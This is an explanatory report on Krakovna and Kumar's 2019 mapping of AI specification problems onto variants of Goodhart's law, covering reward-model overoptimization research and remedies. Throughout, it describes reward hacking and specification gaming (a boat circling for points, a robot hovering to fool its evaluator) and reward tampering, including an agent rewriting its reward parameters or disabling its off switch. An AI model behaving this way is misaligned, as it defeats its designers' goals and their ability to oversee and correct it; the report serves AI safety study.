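# Krakovna and Kumar's mapping of specification problems onto Goodhart's law

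## The two classifications and how the post joins them

In AI safety, a specification problem is a mismatch between what a system's designers want and the objective the system pursues. Goodhart's law, an older idea from economics, says that a statistical measure that works well as an indicator tends to stop working once it becomes a target. In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law* (August 2019), Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar treated specification problems as instances of Goodhart's law and tried to work out which kind of problem corresponds to which kind of Goodhart failure.

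Krakovna and Kumar both worked at DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. They posted the short essay on 19 August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing technical AI safety research, and Krakovna had a copy on her own blog by the next day. Researchers had already drawn up several classifications of safety problems, each with its own vocabulary. Krakovna and Kumar wanted to fit two of them together. They hoped that one consistent classification would lead people to solutions that work for a whole class of problems, including problems nobody had noticed yet.

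Two months before their August 2019 post on specification problems, Krakovna and Kumar had tried something similar with proposals for building safe AI. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019), which they both co-wrote, redrew the leading proposals in a single graphical notation that shows what an agent controls, knows and optimises.

### DeepMind's three-part scheme

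One of the two classifications came from DeepMind. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team launched a research blog in September 2018 with *Building safe artificial intelligence*, which sorted technical safety work into specification, robustness and assurance. Krakovna, writing as Vika in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018), relayed their view that the three areas covered enough ground to organise current and future research, though they expected their views to change over time.

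*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate the differences between specification, robustness and assurance. If the robot is rewarded for collecting dirt, it may learn to puncture its own bag and pick up the same dirt endlessly. This is a specification problem because the robot does well by the measure its designers gave it but badly by the one they cared about. If it breaks a vase, having never encountered one in training, that is a robustness problem. Assurance concerns whether people can understand and control the robot, for instance by interpreting its control policy or switching it off safely.

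Others adopted the scheme, including CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which used the same three headings for a series of briefs on AI safety. Newer schemes divide the field a little differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specifying and validating the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that the system meets it. It still places reward hacking under specification, but it places robustness under both design and verification.

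Krakovna and Kumar set out to map only the specification branch. Ortega and Maini had divided that branch by where things go wrong between the designers' wishes and the system's behaviour, using three descriptions of the system's objective. In their CSET brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain these descriptions with the example of a robot that has to move a mug.

The *ideal specification* is a perfect description of what the designers want: the mug arrives in the right place, within a certain time, and neither the mug nor anything else breaks. The *design specification* is the objective that the designers state for the system. Here it might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is the objective that an observer could recover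 from what the robot then does. If the robot always delivers the mug on time and always sets it down hard enough to chip it, its behaviour fits an objective in which chips count for nothing. (Rudner and Toner use the term for the observed behaviour itself. Krakovna and Kumar mean the objective behind it, which lets them compare all the specifications as things of the same kind.)

*Design problems* are gaps between the ideal and the design specification, which arise when the designers state the wrong objective. They include side effects, where the system damages something that the stated objective leaves out. *Emergent problems* are gaps between the design and the revealed specification, where the system behaves as though it had a different objective from the one the designers stated. The standard example is tampering, in which the system raises its measured reward by changing the process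 that produces or reports it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down as soon as somebody relies on it to control something. The better-known later wording is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains why this happens. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that at least four mechanisms cause the breakdown, and gave a basketball example for each.

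David Manheim helped Garrabrant turn his post into a paper the following year. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. How much this matters depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, which is why they consider the subject especially urgent for AI.

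In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps in basketball, but the player Garrabrant considers the best is only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse. In *extremal Goodhart*, optimising the proxy leads to situations where it no longer tracks the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

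*Causal Goodhart* occurs when an intervention raises the proxy through a causal path that does not include the goal. Garrabrant imagines someone who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with basketball skill, and starts practising basketball. (Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other examples.) In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent with a different goal exploits the proxy. For example, if teams pick players by height, aspiring professionals may lie about their height.

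These mechanisms have different requirements. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, as when a scout ranks people by height and signs the tallest. Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the world. Garrabrant's test for it is whether the effect goes away when one samples cases where the proxy is already high instead of making it high. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the types often occur together in practice, and that their categories do not match what Goodhart himself was discussing, since he never set out his law formally.

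Before anyone had joined the two classifications, Bell (2018), in *Motivation for this group, Goodhart's Law*, assigned a Cambridge reading group both the DeepMind post and Manheim and Garrabrant's paper for the same evening in October 2018. Ten months later, Krakovna and Kumar tried to match the entries one by one.

### From three specifications to five

Krakovna and Kumar started with the idea that design problems are regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, and emergent problems are causal ones. They write U* for the true objective and U for the proxy, such as a reward function, that the system optimises instead.

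There is some reason to expect this to work. Designers pick one objective out of many they could have written, which is a kind of selection, and regressional and extremal Goodhart are the effects that selection alone can produce. The finished system acts on its surroundings, and causal Goodhart comes from acting. Krakovna and Kumar note this fit, but it is loose. The designers choose the reward function, but the optimisation that pushes a proxy outside its usual range mostly happens later, when the system maximises that function.

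Krakovna and Kumar needed more than DeepMind's three specifications, so they added a level inside each of the two gaps between them. The gap between the ideal and design specifications covered two Goodhart types, and nothing in DeepMind's scheme marked the boundary between regressional and extremal effects. The gap between the design and revealed specifications included everything from the stated objective to the finished behaviour, which was too broad to show where a causal effect enters.

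They put the *model specification* between the ideal and design specifications. It is the best approximation of the ideal specification that a chosen formalism can express. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, the designers first choose how to represent the states of the world. The model specification is then the reward function over those states that best captures their preferences. Suppose the mug robot's states record only the time and the positions of objects. No reward function over those states can depend on whether the mug is chipped, so the designers would need a richer formalism to account for chips. The designers may also write a worse reward function than the best one available to them, which they can fix by rewriting it within the same formalism.

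They put the *implementation specification* between the design and revealed specifications. It is the code that actually runs, for the agent and for its environment. Their example is an executable Linux binary. A robot could overwrite a running program, which it couldn't do to a formula on paper. Everitt and colleagues had pointed out in June that a physical system computes the reward, and that the agent may be able to change that system because it is part of the world. If the robot's software finds the mug by a tag stuck to its side, the robot could peel off the tag and carry only that to the right place.

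Some writers don't separate the stated objective from the code. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, a later DeepMind paper, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe the design specification as what the designer actually implements. Rudner and Toner describe it as the specification actually incorporated into the system. If either description is read literally, a bug in the reward code is part of the design specification, so a robot exploiting the bug would have a design problem, not an emergent one. But Kenton and colleagues also say that a capable agent may tamper with its feedback even when the supplied objective is correct, which is easier to express with a separate level for the code.

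Krakovna and Kumar use five levels but note that one could define more between design and implementation, such as one for pseudocode. The five levels have four gaps between them, and the table gives the whole mapping.

| Gap | Kind of problem | Goodhart type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | Model design: the formalism cannot express what the designers want | Regressional | The mug robot's states leave out chips, so no reward function can penalise them |
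| Model to design | Proxy design: specification gaming and side effects | Extremal | A boat in a racing game goes in circles, hitting the same reward blocks, instead of following the track |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal | An agent that should deliver diamonds alters its reward function so that rocks earn reward |
| Implementation to revealed | Robustness problems, including mesa-optimisers | No single type | A system takes unsafe actions while exploring |

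The boat, the diamonds and the unsafe exploration are Krakovna and Kumar's examples. They give no example of the gap between ideal and model, so this report uses the mug. They also say they are unsure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects. The mug example shows why one might doubt it, because leaving chips out altogether looks more like a systematic error than noise.

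Krakovna and Kumar began with the specification branch of DeepMind's scheme, but the last gap in their chain, between implementation and revealed behaviour, is the only one that falls in the robustness branch. Their opening claim that emergent problems are causal Goodhart effects therefore applies, once refined, only to the gap between design and implementation.

Krakovna and Kumar do not explain why robustness problems get no Goodhart type of their own, but a contrast in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) suggests a reason. An agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, because it would probably collect more reward if it were more robust, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. When a robot falls down the stairs while exploring, both its reward and its designers' goal suffer, so the proxy has not diverged from the goal and there is no Goodhart effect to classify.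 Mesa-optimisers complicate this explanation because they are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach an objective, which may differ from the one in training. Krakovna and Kumar think this difference can take any of the four Goodhart forms.

Adversarial Goodhart has no row in the table, and Krakovna and Kumar say its place in the mapping is unclear. They suppose that adversarial effects can arise anywhere between the ideal and the implementation specification, because an adversary can exploit any difference between U* and U. The omission is awkward because Garrabrant considered adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Garrabrant also wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, but tampering is one if Krakovna and Kumar have classified it correctly.

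## Choosing the objective: regressional and extremal Goodhart

The first two gaps in Krakovna and Kumar's chain, which they label regressional and extremal, arise while the designers are still choosing the objective. The labels matter because Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of his four types. If he is right and the mapping holds, designers who have written the best objective their formalism allows can optimise it as hard as they like.

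### Selecting for noise

Even the best proxy in a formalism will usually give the wrong option the highest score. Suppose one option scores highest on the true objective U* and another scores highest on the proxy U. A system that maximises U picks the second option, which must have a larger error in its favour than the first. Selecting for U therefore also selects for error, which is why Krakovna and Kumar call this gap regressional.

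Manheim and Garrabrant model the error as random noise. In Krakovna and Kumar's notation their formula is

$$U = U^* + e$$

where e is normally distributed and independent of U*. Suppose that U* and e are both standard normals, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that some option scores U = 4. The 4 is the sum of two quantities with the same distribution, so by symmetry each contributes half of it on average. The option's expected U* is 2. More generally, when both means are zero,

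$$\mathbb{E}[U^* \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(U^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

With an error variance of 3, the option that scores 4 would have an expected U* of only 1.

Designers who took the score at face value will be disappointed, but they have still picked the right option. If U* and the error are independent standard normals, an option that scores 3 has an expected U* of 1.5, and expected U* keeps rising with U however high U goes. Garrabrant therefore advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value in a purely regressional case and expecting its true value to be lower. A second proxy with independent errors can show how much lower, as held-out test data do in machine learning.

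*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart is just the error that comes with any imperfect measurement, and not a case of Goodhart's law. For example, height was an imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone selected on it, and if taller players remain better on average, it has not become a worse guide among the tallest.

### Where the maxima lie

For the gap between the model and design specifications, Krakovna and Kumar assume that the designers try to choose U so that the behaviour they want maximises it. They describe two ways this can go wrong.

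Their first case is a boat race in the game Coast Runners, which the designers wanted the boat to finish as quickly as possible. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the failure to a shaping reward, which is given on the way to the goal to make the task easier to learn. The boat earned this reward by hitting green blocks along the track. The payoffs below are invented.

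| Boat's strategy | U (blocks hit) | U* (racing well) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the course to the finish | 10 | 10 |
| Follows the course but cuts some corners | 8 | 8 |
| Wanders off the course | 3 | 3 |
| Circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly | 20 | 0 |

Following the course is a local maximum of U, since small departures from it lower the score. A designer who looked only at ordinary racing would see U and U* rise and fall together. The global maximum is the circling, far away from anything the designer had in mind. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal Goodhart due to *regime change*, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for a proxy whose relation to the goal differs between regions:

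$$U^* = \begin{cases} U + x & \text{if } U \le a \\ U + y & \text{if } U > a \end{cases}$$

In the table, x is 0, a is 10 and y is −20. Krakovna and colleagues add that shaping rewards can change the best strategy unless they are potential-based. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based reward equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, so a boat that returns to its starting point gets a total of zero from it.

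The other case is a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room. The designers' objective, U, doesn't depend on whether the vase is intact, even though that matters. These payoffs are invented too.

| Robot's route | U (reaching the far side) | U* (also keeping the vase) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes around the vase | 10 | 10 |
| Goes through the vase | 10 | 2 |
| Stops halfway | 4 | 4 |

The route the designers want and the destructive one are both global maxima of U, so U does not favour either. Each yes-or-no detail of the room that U ignores can double the number of outcomes tied for first place, so ten omissions can leave 1,024, of which the designers want only one. Krakovna and Kumar call this extremal Goodhart due to *model insufficiency*, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's term for a proxy that is too simple. Such a proxy is roughly accurate in ordinary conditions, but optimisation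 moves the system into conditions where it is not. In the formula, the error becomes a function of the state s, so that U(s) = U*(s) + e(s), and a system that searches over states can find those where e(s) is large.

A small change to U can put the robot in much the same position as the boat. If U also rewards speed and the route through the vase is a little shorter, that route might score 11 instead of 10. The careful route would then no longer be a global maximum, but Krakovna and Kumar's account of side effects requires it to be one.

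### Taking the proxy less literally

Krakovna and Kumar list three remedies for badly written proxies and describe them all as ways of taking the proxy less literally.

*Quantilization* takes a reference distribution of ordinary behaviour, ranks that behaviour by U, and chooses at random from the top fraction. Suppose human players supply the reference for the boat race, and one in a thousand of their runs goes in circles. Those runs all fall in the top 10 per cent by U, so a quantilizer that samples from the top 10 per cent goes in circles one time in a hundred, while a maximiser does so every time. The protection depends on how safe the reference behaviour is, and the quantilizer also passes up excellent strategies that are unusual.

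*Inverse reward design* avoids extrapolation by having the agent treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designers wanted in the situations they were thinking of. Many different true objectives could have led someone to write a reward for hitting blocks during ordinary laps, and those objectives assign different values to endless circling. An agent that plans cautiously across all of them sticks to behaviour that does well on most.

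*Impact measures* add a term for preferences the designers left out. The agent loses reward for changing its surroundings relative to some baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Any penalty for broken objects breaks the tie in the vase table, even if the designers never thought of vases. But the penalty also applies to changes the designers wanted, so they must choose its weight carefully. It would do little to stop the boat from going in circles, which need not leave any lasting change.

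### Where the line falls

Krakovna and Kumar are unsure about the line between regressional and extremal effects because a poor choice of formalism could make the model specification deviate systematically from the ideal, and systematic error can produce extremal effects.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions make the doubt hard to dismiss. In their example of model insufficiency, someone uses a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, but selection then moves towards regions where those terms are large. They classify this as extremal Goodhart, although the fault may lie entirely in the chosen class of functions.

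An invented case shows the conflict. A delivery robot has five speeds, whose true values to the designers, from slowest to fastest, are 2, 5, 7, 8 and 3, because at top speed the robot starts to break things. The formalism allows only rewards that are straight-line functions of speed. The least-squares line values the speeds at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. A robot that maximises this reward runs at top speed, which is worth 3, when a speed chosen at random would be worth 5 on average. No straight line fits the true values better, so in Krakovna and Kumar's scheme the whole error lies between ideal and model and counts as regressional, although it is extremal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions.

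The error's behaviour matters here, and the stage at which the error enters does not determine that behaviour. For example, the mug robot from the previous section has states that don't record whether a mug is chipped. If mugs chip because some have hidden flaws, the robot's choices make no difference and the omission acts like noise. If they chip because the robot puts them down too fast, a reward for speed will lead the robot to chip mugs. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar division when they discuss a proxy that depends on an extra cause that the designers ignored. The extra cause worsens regressional Goodhart if its distribution matches the error that the designers had assumed. If the distribution is different, they call the problem model insufficiency, and if the cause acts nonlinearly, they call it regime change.

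The distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart would matter less if both called for the same precautions. Manheim took roughly that view in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018). He described both as mistakes of over-optimisation and expected closely related strategies to work for them. He recommended limiting the system's optimisation power, or using a metric that people can correct as they go, and warned against unconstrained optimisation of any fixed metric. This is stricter than Garrabrant's advice to take the highest-scoring option when the error is purely regressional. Later mathematical results give reasons to prefer the stricter advice.

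### When plain noise is not benign

The reassuring result above depended on normal distributions, whose tails thin out very fast. When two normal quantities add up to a very high score, both are probably fairly high. With *heavy-tailed* distributions, whose tails shrink more slowly than any exponential, a very high score usually comes from one extreme value.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) kept the proxy U = U* + e, with the error e independent of U*, and modelled optimisation as keeping only options with U above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of U* is sufficiently lighter, the expected U* of the remaining options falls back to the average U* of all options as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and U* has no upper limit, expected U* grows without bound.

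For example, U* can stay a standard normal while the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. This error has a variance of 0.75, smaller than the standard normal error's variance of 1.

| Score U | Expected U* with normal error | Expected U* with power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | about 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 | about 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.04 |

With the power-law error, an option that scores 4 is a much better bet than one that scores 100. This is regressional Goodhart by definition, because the relation between U and U* stays the same at high scores and the error is still independent noise, but Garrabrant's advice to take the highest proxy value fails.

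*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) supports a similar conclusion by tracking the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. As selection tightens, the correlation shrinks towards zero extremely slowly if errors are normal, but turns negative if the goal is bounded and errors follow a power law. An option with a low goal value needs a huge error to clear the selection threshold, and a power-law error that large tends to overshoot by a wide margin, so the worst of the selected options often have the best scores. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly calculate that a correlation of 0.9 between goal and measure justifies selecting no more narrowly than the top 49 per cent, and that safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

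If the error is independent of the goal, the options that clear a threshold cannot be worse on average than a random pick, because options with higher U* always have a better chance of clearing it. "Catastrophic" in Kwa and colleagues' title therefore means that all the optimisation was wasted. Without independence, this guarantee fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens, because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors.

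Dependence between the goal and the error doesn't always do harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the two as correlated normal variables. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises in proportion to the threshold. They also give a heavy-tailed example where low-value options tend to have large errors, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Optimisation can also fail when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe an unbiased proxy that is exact for very good and very bad options but has normal errors with variance 4 for options within one standard deviation of the average. Nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre options, so the expected gain from optimising tends to zero.

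Regressional Goodhart is benign when the errors are independent and light-tailed. A designer can't assume either condition just because the objective is the best the formalism allows. There is no particular reason to expect what a formalism leaves out to be independent of what the designers want.

### What happened with reward models

The best-known measurements come from language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far this optimisation could go before the answers got worse. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back 10 per cent of these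 for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score trains the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score R rose and then fell, following

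$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

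Gao and colleagues then interpreted their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. They derived the noise formula given earlier and pointed out that it rules out a decline, because the gold score always rises with the proxy score. Either the noise violated their assumptions or another type of Goodhart effect was at work, and they expected that extremal Goodhart was mainly responsible. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They attributed the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, and the shortfall of α below the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart.

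This reading gives a rough test of Krakovna and Kumar's mapping. A larger reward model can represent more functions, so it resembles a richer formalism, and on their mapping it should mainly reduce the regressional part. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all reward model sizes, while β fell as the models grew. That counts against the mapping, but not decisively, because a larger network also learns more from the same data, which improves the written proxy.

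Kwa and colleagues later tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. Since independent light-tailed error would not have produced a decline, they think the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably depended on the true quality of the answers. That fits the extremal explanation, because people may also dislike the answers that exploit the proxy's mistakes.

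Later work has found the same rise and fall in settings well beyond the original one. *Direct preference optimization* trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it degrades in a similar way when optimized too far. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first improves and then drops as n grows. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses that question by treating data and distance from the original model as separate budgets.

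The choice of optimisation method also matters. Developers commonly penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point, but Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model can raise its average reward a great deal, while barely increasing its divergence, by very rarely producing an answer whose reward is enormously overestimated. Best-of-n can do this less easily because it has only n answers to choose from. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails, but not power laws.

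Most of the newer remedies limit how hard the system optimises. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes the strength of selection when the model is answering. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves more generally that even an imperfect proxy can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead keeps n large and lowers the scores of answers that look atypical, an approach that resembles inverse reward design. With this change, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as n grew.

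## Building and training the system: causal Goodhart, learned goals and adversaries

Designers have to implement their stated objective in code that runs on a machine, and a capable system may be able to interfere with that machine. Krakovna and Kumar call this tampering and classify it as causal Goodhart. It is the only match in their mapping that they can draw as a diagram.

### Tampering as a causal graph

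$$U^* \rightarrow U \leftarrow W$$

The left arrow shows the effect the designers rely on, which is that the measured reward (U) goes up when the agent does what they want (U*). W also affects the reward, so an agent can raise U by changing W, without changing U*.

Krakovna and Kumar suggest that W could be the parameters of the reward function, the human feedback that trains a learned reward function, the way the agent's observations depend on the world, or the status of a shutdown button. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of several. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code within the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. A self-driving car might stop driving after discovering that a fault in its GPS receiver makes it appear to have arrived.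 The shutdown button fits the graph less well. A diamond-gathering robot that disables its off switch has more time to gather diamonds, so U* rises along with U unless U* also includes the designers' wish to be able to stop the robot.

The post's main example, Rocks and Diamonds, comes from the same paper, which Krakovna and Kumar co-wrote. An agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. With D diamonds and K rocks in the goal area, its reward at each time step is

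$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot D + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot K$$

Each parameter θ is a tile on the grid, and stepping on it switches its value between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits that tile, the parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. They start reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks until it visits the user tile.

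The grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and we assume the goal area has room for all three. An agent that passes the user and delivers the diamond earns 1 per time step. If it walks around the user and delivers the rocks, it earns 2. It can earn 3 by also switching the diamond parameter to +1 and delivering everything, which is what Everitt and colleagues expect an optimal standard agent to do. Krakovna and Kumar define U* here as the number of diamonds delivered. By that measure the tampering does no damage, because U* stays at 1 while U rises from 1 to 3. But under the intended reward function, which subtracts rocks, the outcome is worth −1.

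Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary description of an environment isn't enough to identify tampering. Somebody also has to say which part of the world counts as the reward function and what the agent is supposed to leave alone. Unless two of the grid's tiles are labeled as the reward function, they are just switches that make rocks valuable, and an agent that steps on them is playing well.

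This makes the line between tampering and specification gaming hard to draw. Krakovna and Kumar list the observation parameters as a possible W, which makes fooling the sensors causal. The reward tampering paper describes the same behaviour as a variety of gaming, which Krakovna and Kumar class as extremal. There are real borderline cases too. A robot learning to grasp an object from human feedback learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the person evaluating it. DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming, which Krakovna and Kumar also co-wrote, counts this as gaming. It also counts a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. Krakovna and Kumar include the environment's code in the implementation specification, so the sliding robot's problem should arise between design and implementation.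 But its failure is extremal Goodhart, because the robot found an odd region of the simulation where the score no longer tracked walking, without changing any W.

### Removing the incentive

Krakovna and Kumar say that the available remedies for tampering modify the causal graph to remove the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues work out how to do this. They say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. On a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through the event, to its reward. If the designers remove every such path, the agent gains nothing by causing the event, however capable it is. If a path remains, the agent may have an incentive to cause the event, but does not necessarily have one.

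For a standard agent, a path runs from its action to the next step's reward parameters and on to its reward. The designers can remove this path by having the agent judge all future states S by the reward function it has now, at step k:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_k)$$

The agent cannot affect θ at step k, because that value is set before it acts. It may still foresee that a later change to θ would lead it to pursue a different objective, and act now to prevent the change. The designers can remove this incentive too, by making the agent plan as though it would keep its present objective. The table compares these designs with two that take the reward function out of the agent's control altogether.

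| Agent | What it maximises | What it does in Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward as the grid will issue it | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything |
| Current function, anticipates changes | Reward by today's parameters, knowing that its later actions may follow different ones | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | Reward by today's parameters, as if they would guide all its later actions | Does not avoid the user, so the correction happens and it gathers diamonds |
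| Direct learning | The intended reward function, with the user's input as evidence about it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The reward function that would have resulted from following a fixed safe policy | Works out that going to the user would have led to a reward for diamonds, and gathers them |

In direct learning, the designers must specify how the user's input relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relationship from data. The counterfactual agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. The guarantees also require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, the agent can alter its reward function to convince others that it will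 cooperate.

Krakovna and Kumar also mention *approval-direction*, in which the agent takes the action its overseer would rate most highly and gets no credit for later outcomes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, likewise explains that remedies for reward tampering work by removing causal links. This is good evidence for the causal label. Krakovna and Kumar hoped that the problems in each class would share solutions, and those in this class do. Impact measures and quantilization leave the path through W in place, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that removing the path doesn't help designers who have written a bad reward function.

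### Tool or separate agent

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant had no good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought this was because most AI did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and where it did, such errors were easy to avoid. He had in mind a mistake about causes, where somebody notices a correlation, raises the proxy and finds that the goal does not follow. A tampering agent doesn't make that mistake, because the proxy U is what it maximises.

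Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart by who acts. It occurs when the *regulator*, the party that uses the metric to pursue the goal, intervenes in a way that breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. One subtype is *metric manipulation*, as when a teacher changes students' grades without affecting what they have learned. They note in a footnote that this example assumes the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is an agent whom someone else is regulating, the case is adversarial Goodhart.

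They call the usual form of that case a *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant model the incentive as adding the regulator's metric to whatever the agent wanted already:

$$G_{\text{agent}} = G_0 + U$$

The agent then finds another cause of the metric, one the regulator had ignored, and changes it. This is Krakovna and Kumar's graph, with W as the ignored cause. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanism is a form of causal Goodhart, but they classify it as adversarial because a second party carries it out.

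Whether tampering is causal or adversarial depends on whether the AI system counts as the designers' tool or a separate actor. Krakovna and Kumar's choice of causal is consistent with their definition of adversarial Goodhart, which requires an agent with a different goal. The cobra breeders wanted money before anyone offered a bounty, but a standard reinforcement learning agent has no such prior goal (G₀), so its only goal is U. Manheim also treats AI systems as possible regulators in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, although the causal failures he describes are honest mistakes, such as killing birds to protect crops when the birds were also eating pests. He expected AI systems to make such mistakes once fully deployed, because in limited tests people carefully choose which actions are available.

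*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* takes the opposite view. It suggests defining wireheading, an older name for this kind of tampering, as adversarial Goodhart in which the agent has so much influence over the reporting that deceiving its principal is easier than achieving the goal. It compares this to executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who inflated reported earnings because their bonuses depended on them.

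The label affects how far to trust the remedies. An agent that only maximises reward has no reason to change W once every path from W to the reward is removed. But a system with some other goal may have reasons to change W that don't appear in a diagram of its reward, and Everitt and colleagues leave such intrinsic objectives for future work.

### Selection and control

In support, Krakovna and Kumar argue that design problems come from selection and emergent problems from control. Their argument relies on the distinction between selection and control that Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew in *Selection vs Control* (2019).

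A *selection* process can try any option, get feedback on its quality and try again. Only the final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tests many candidate solutions and outputs one. A *control* process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world, where every decision matters and changes what the system can do next.

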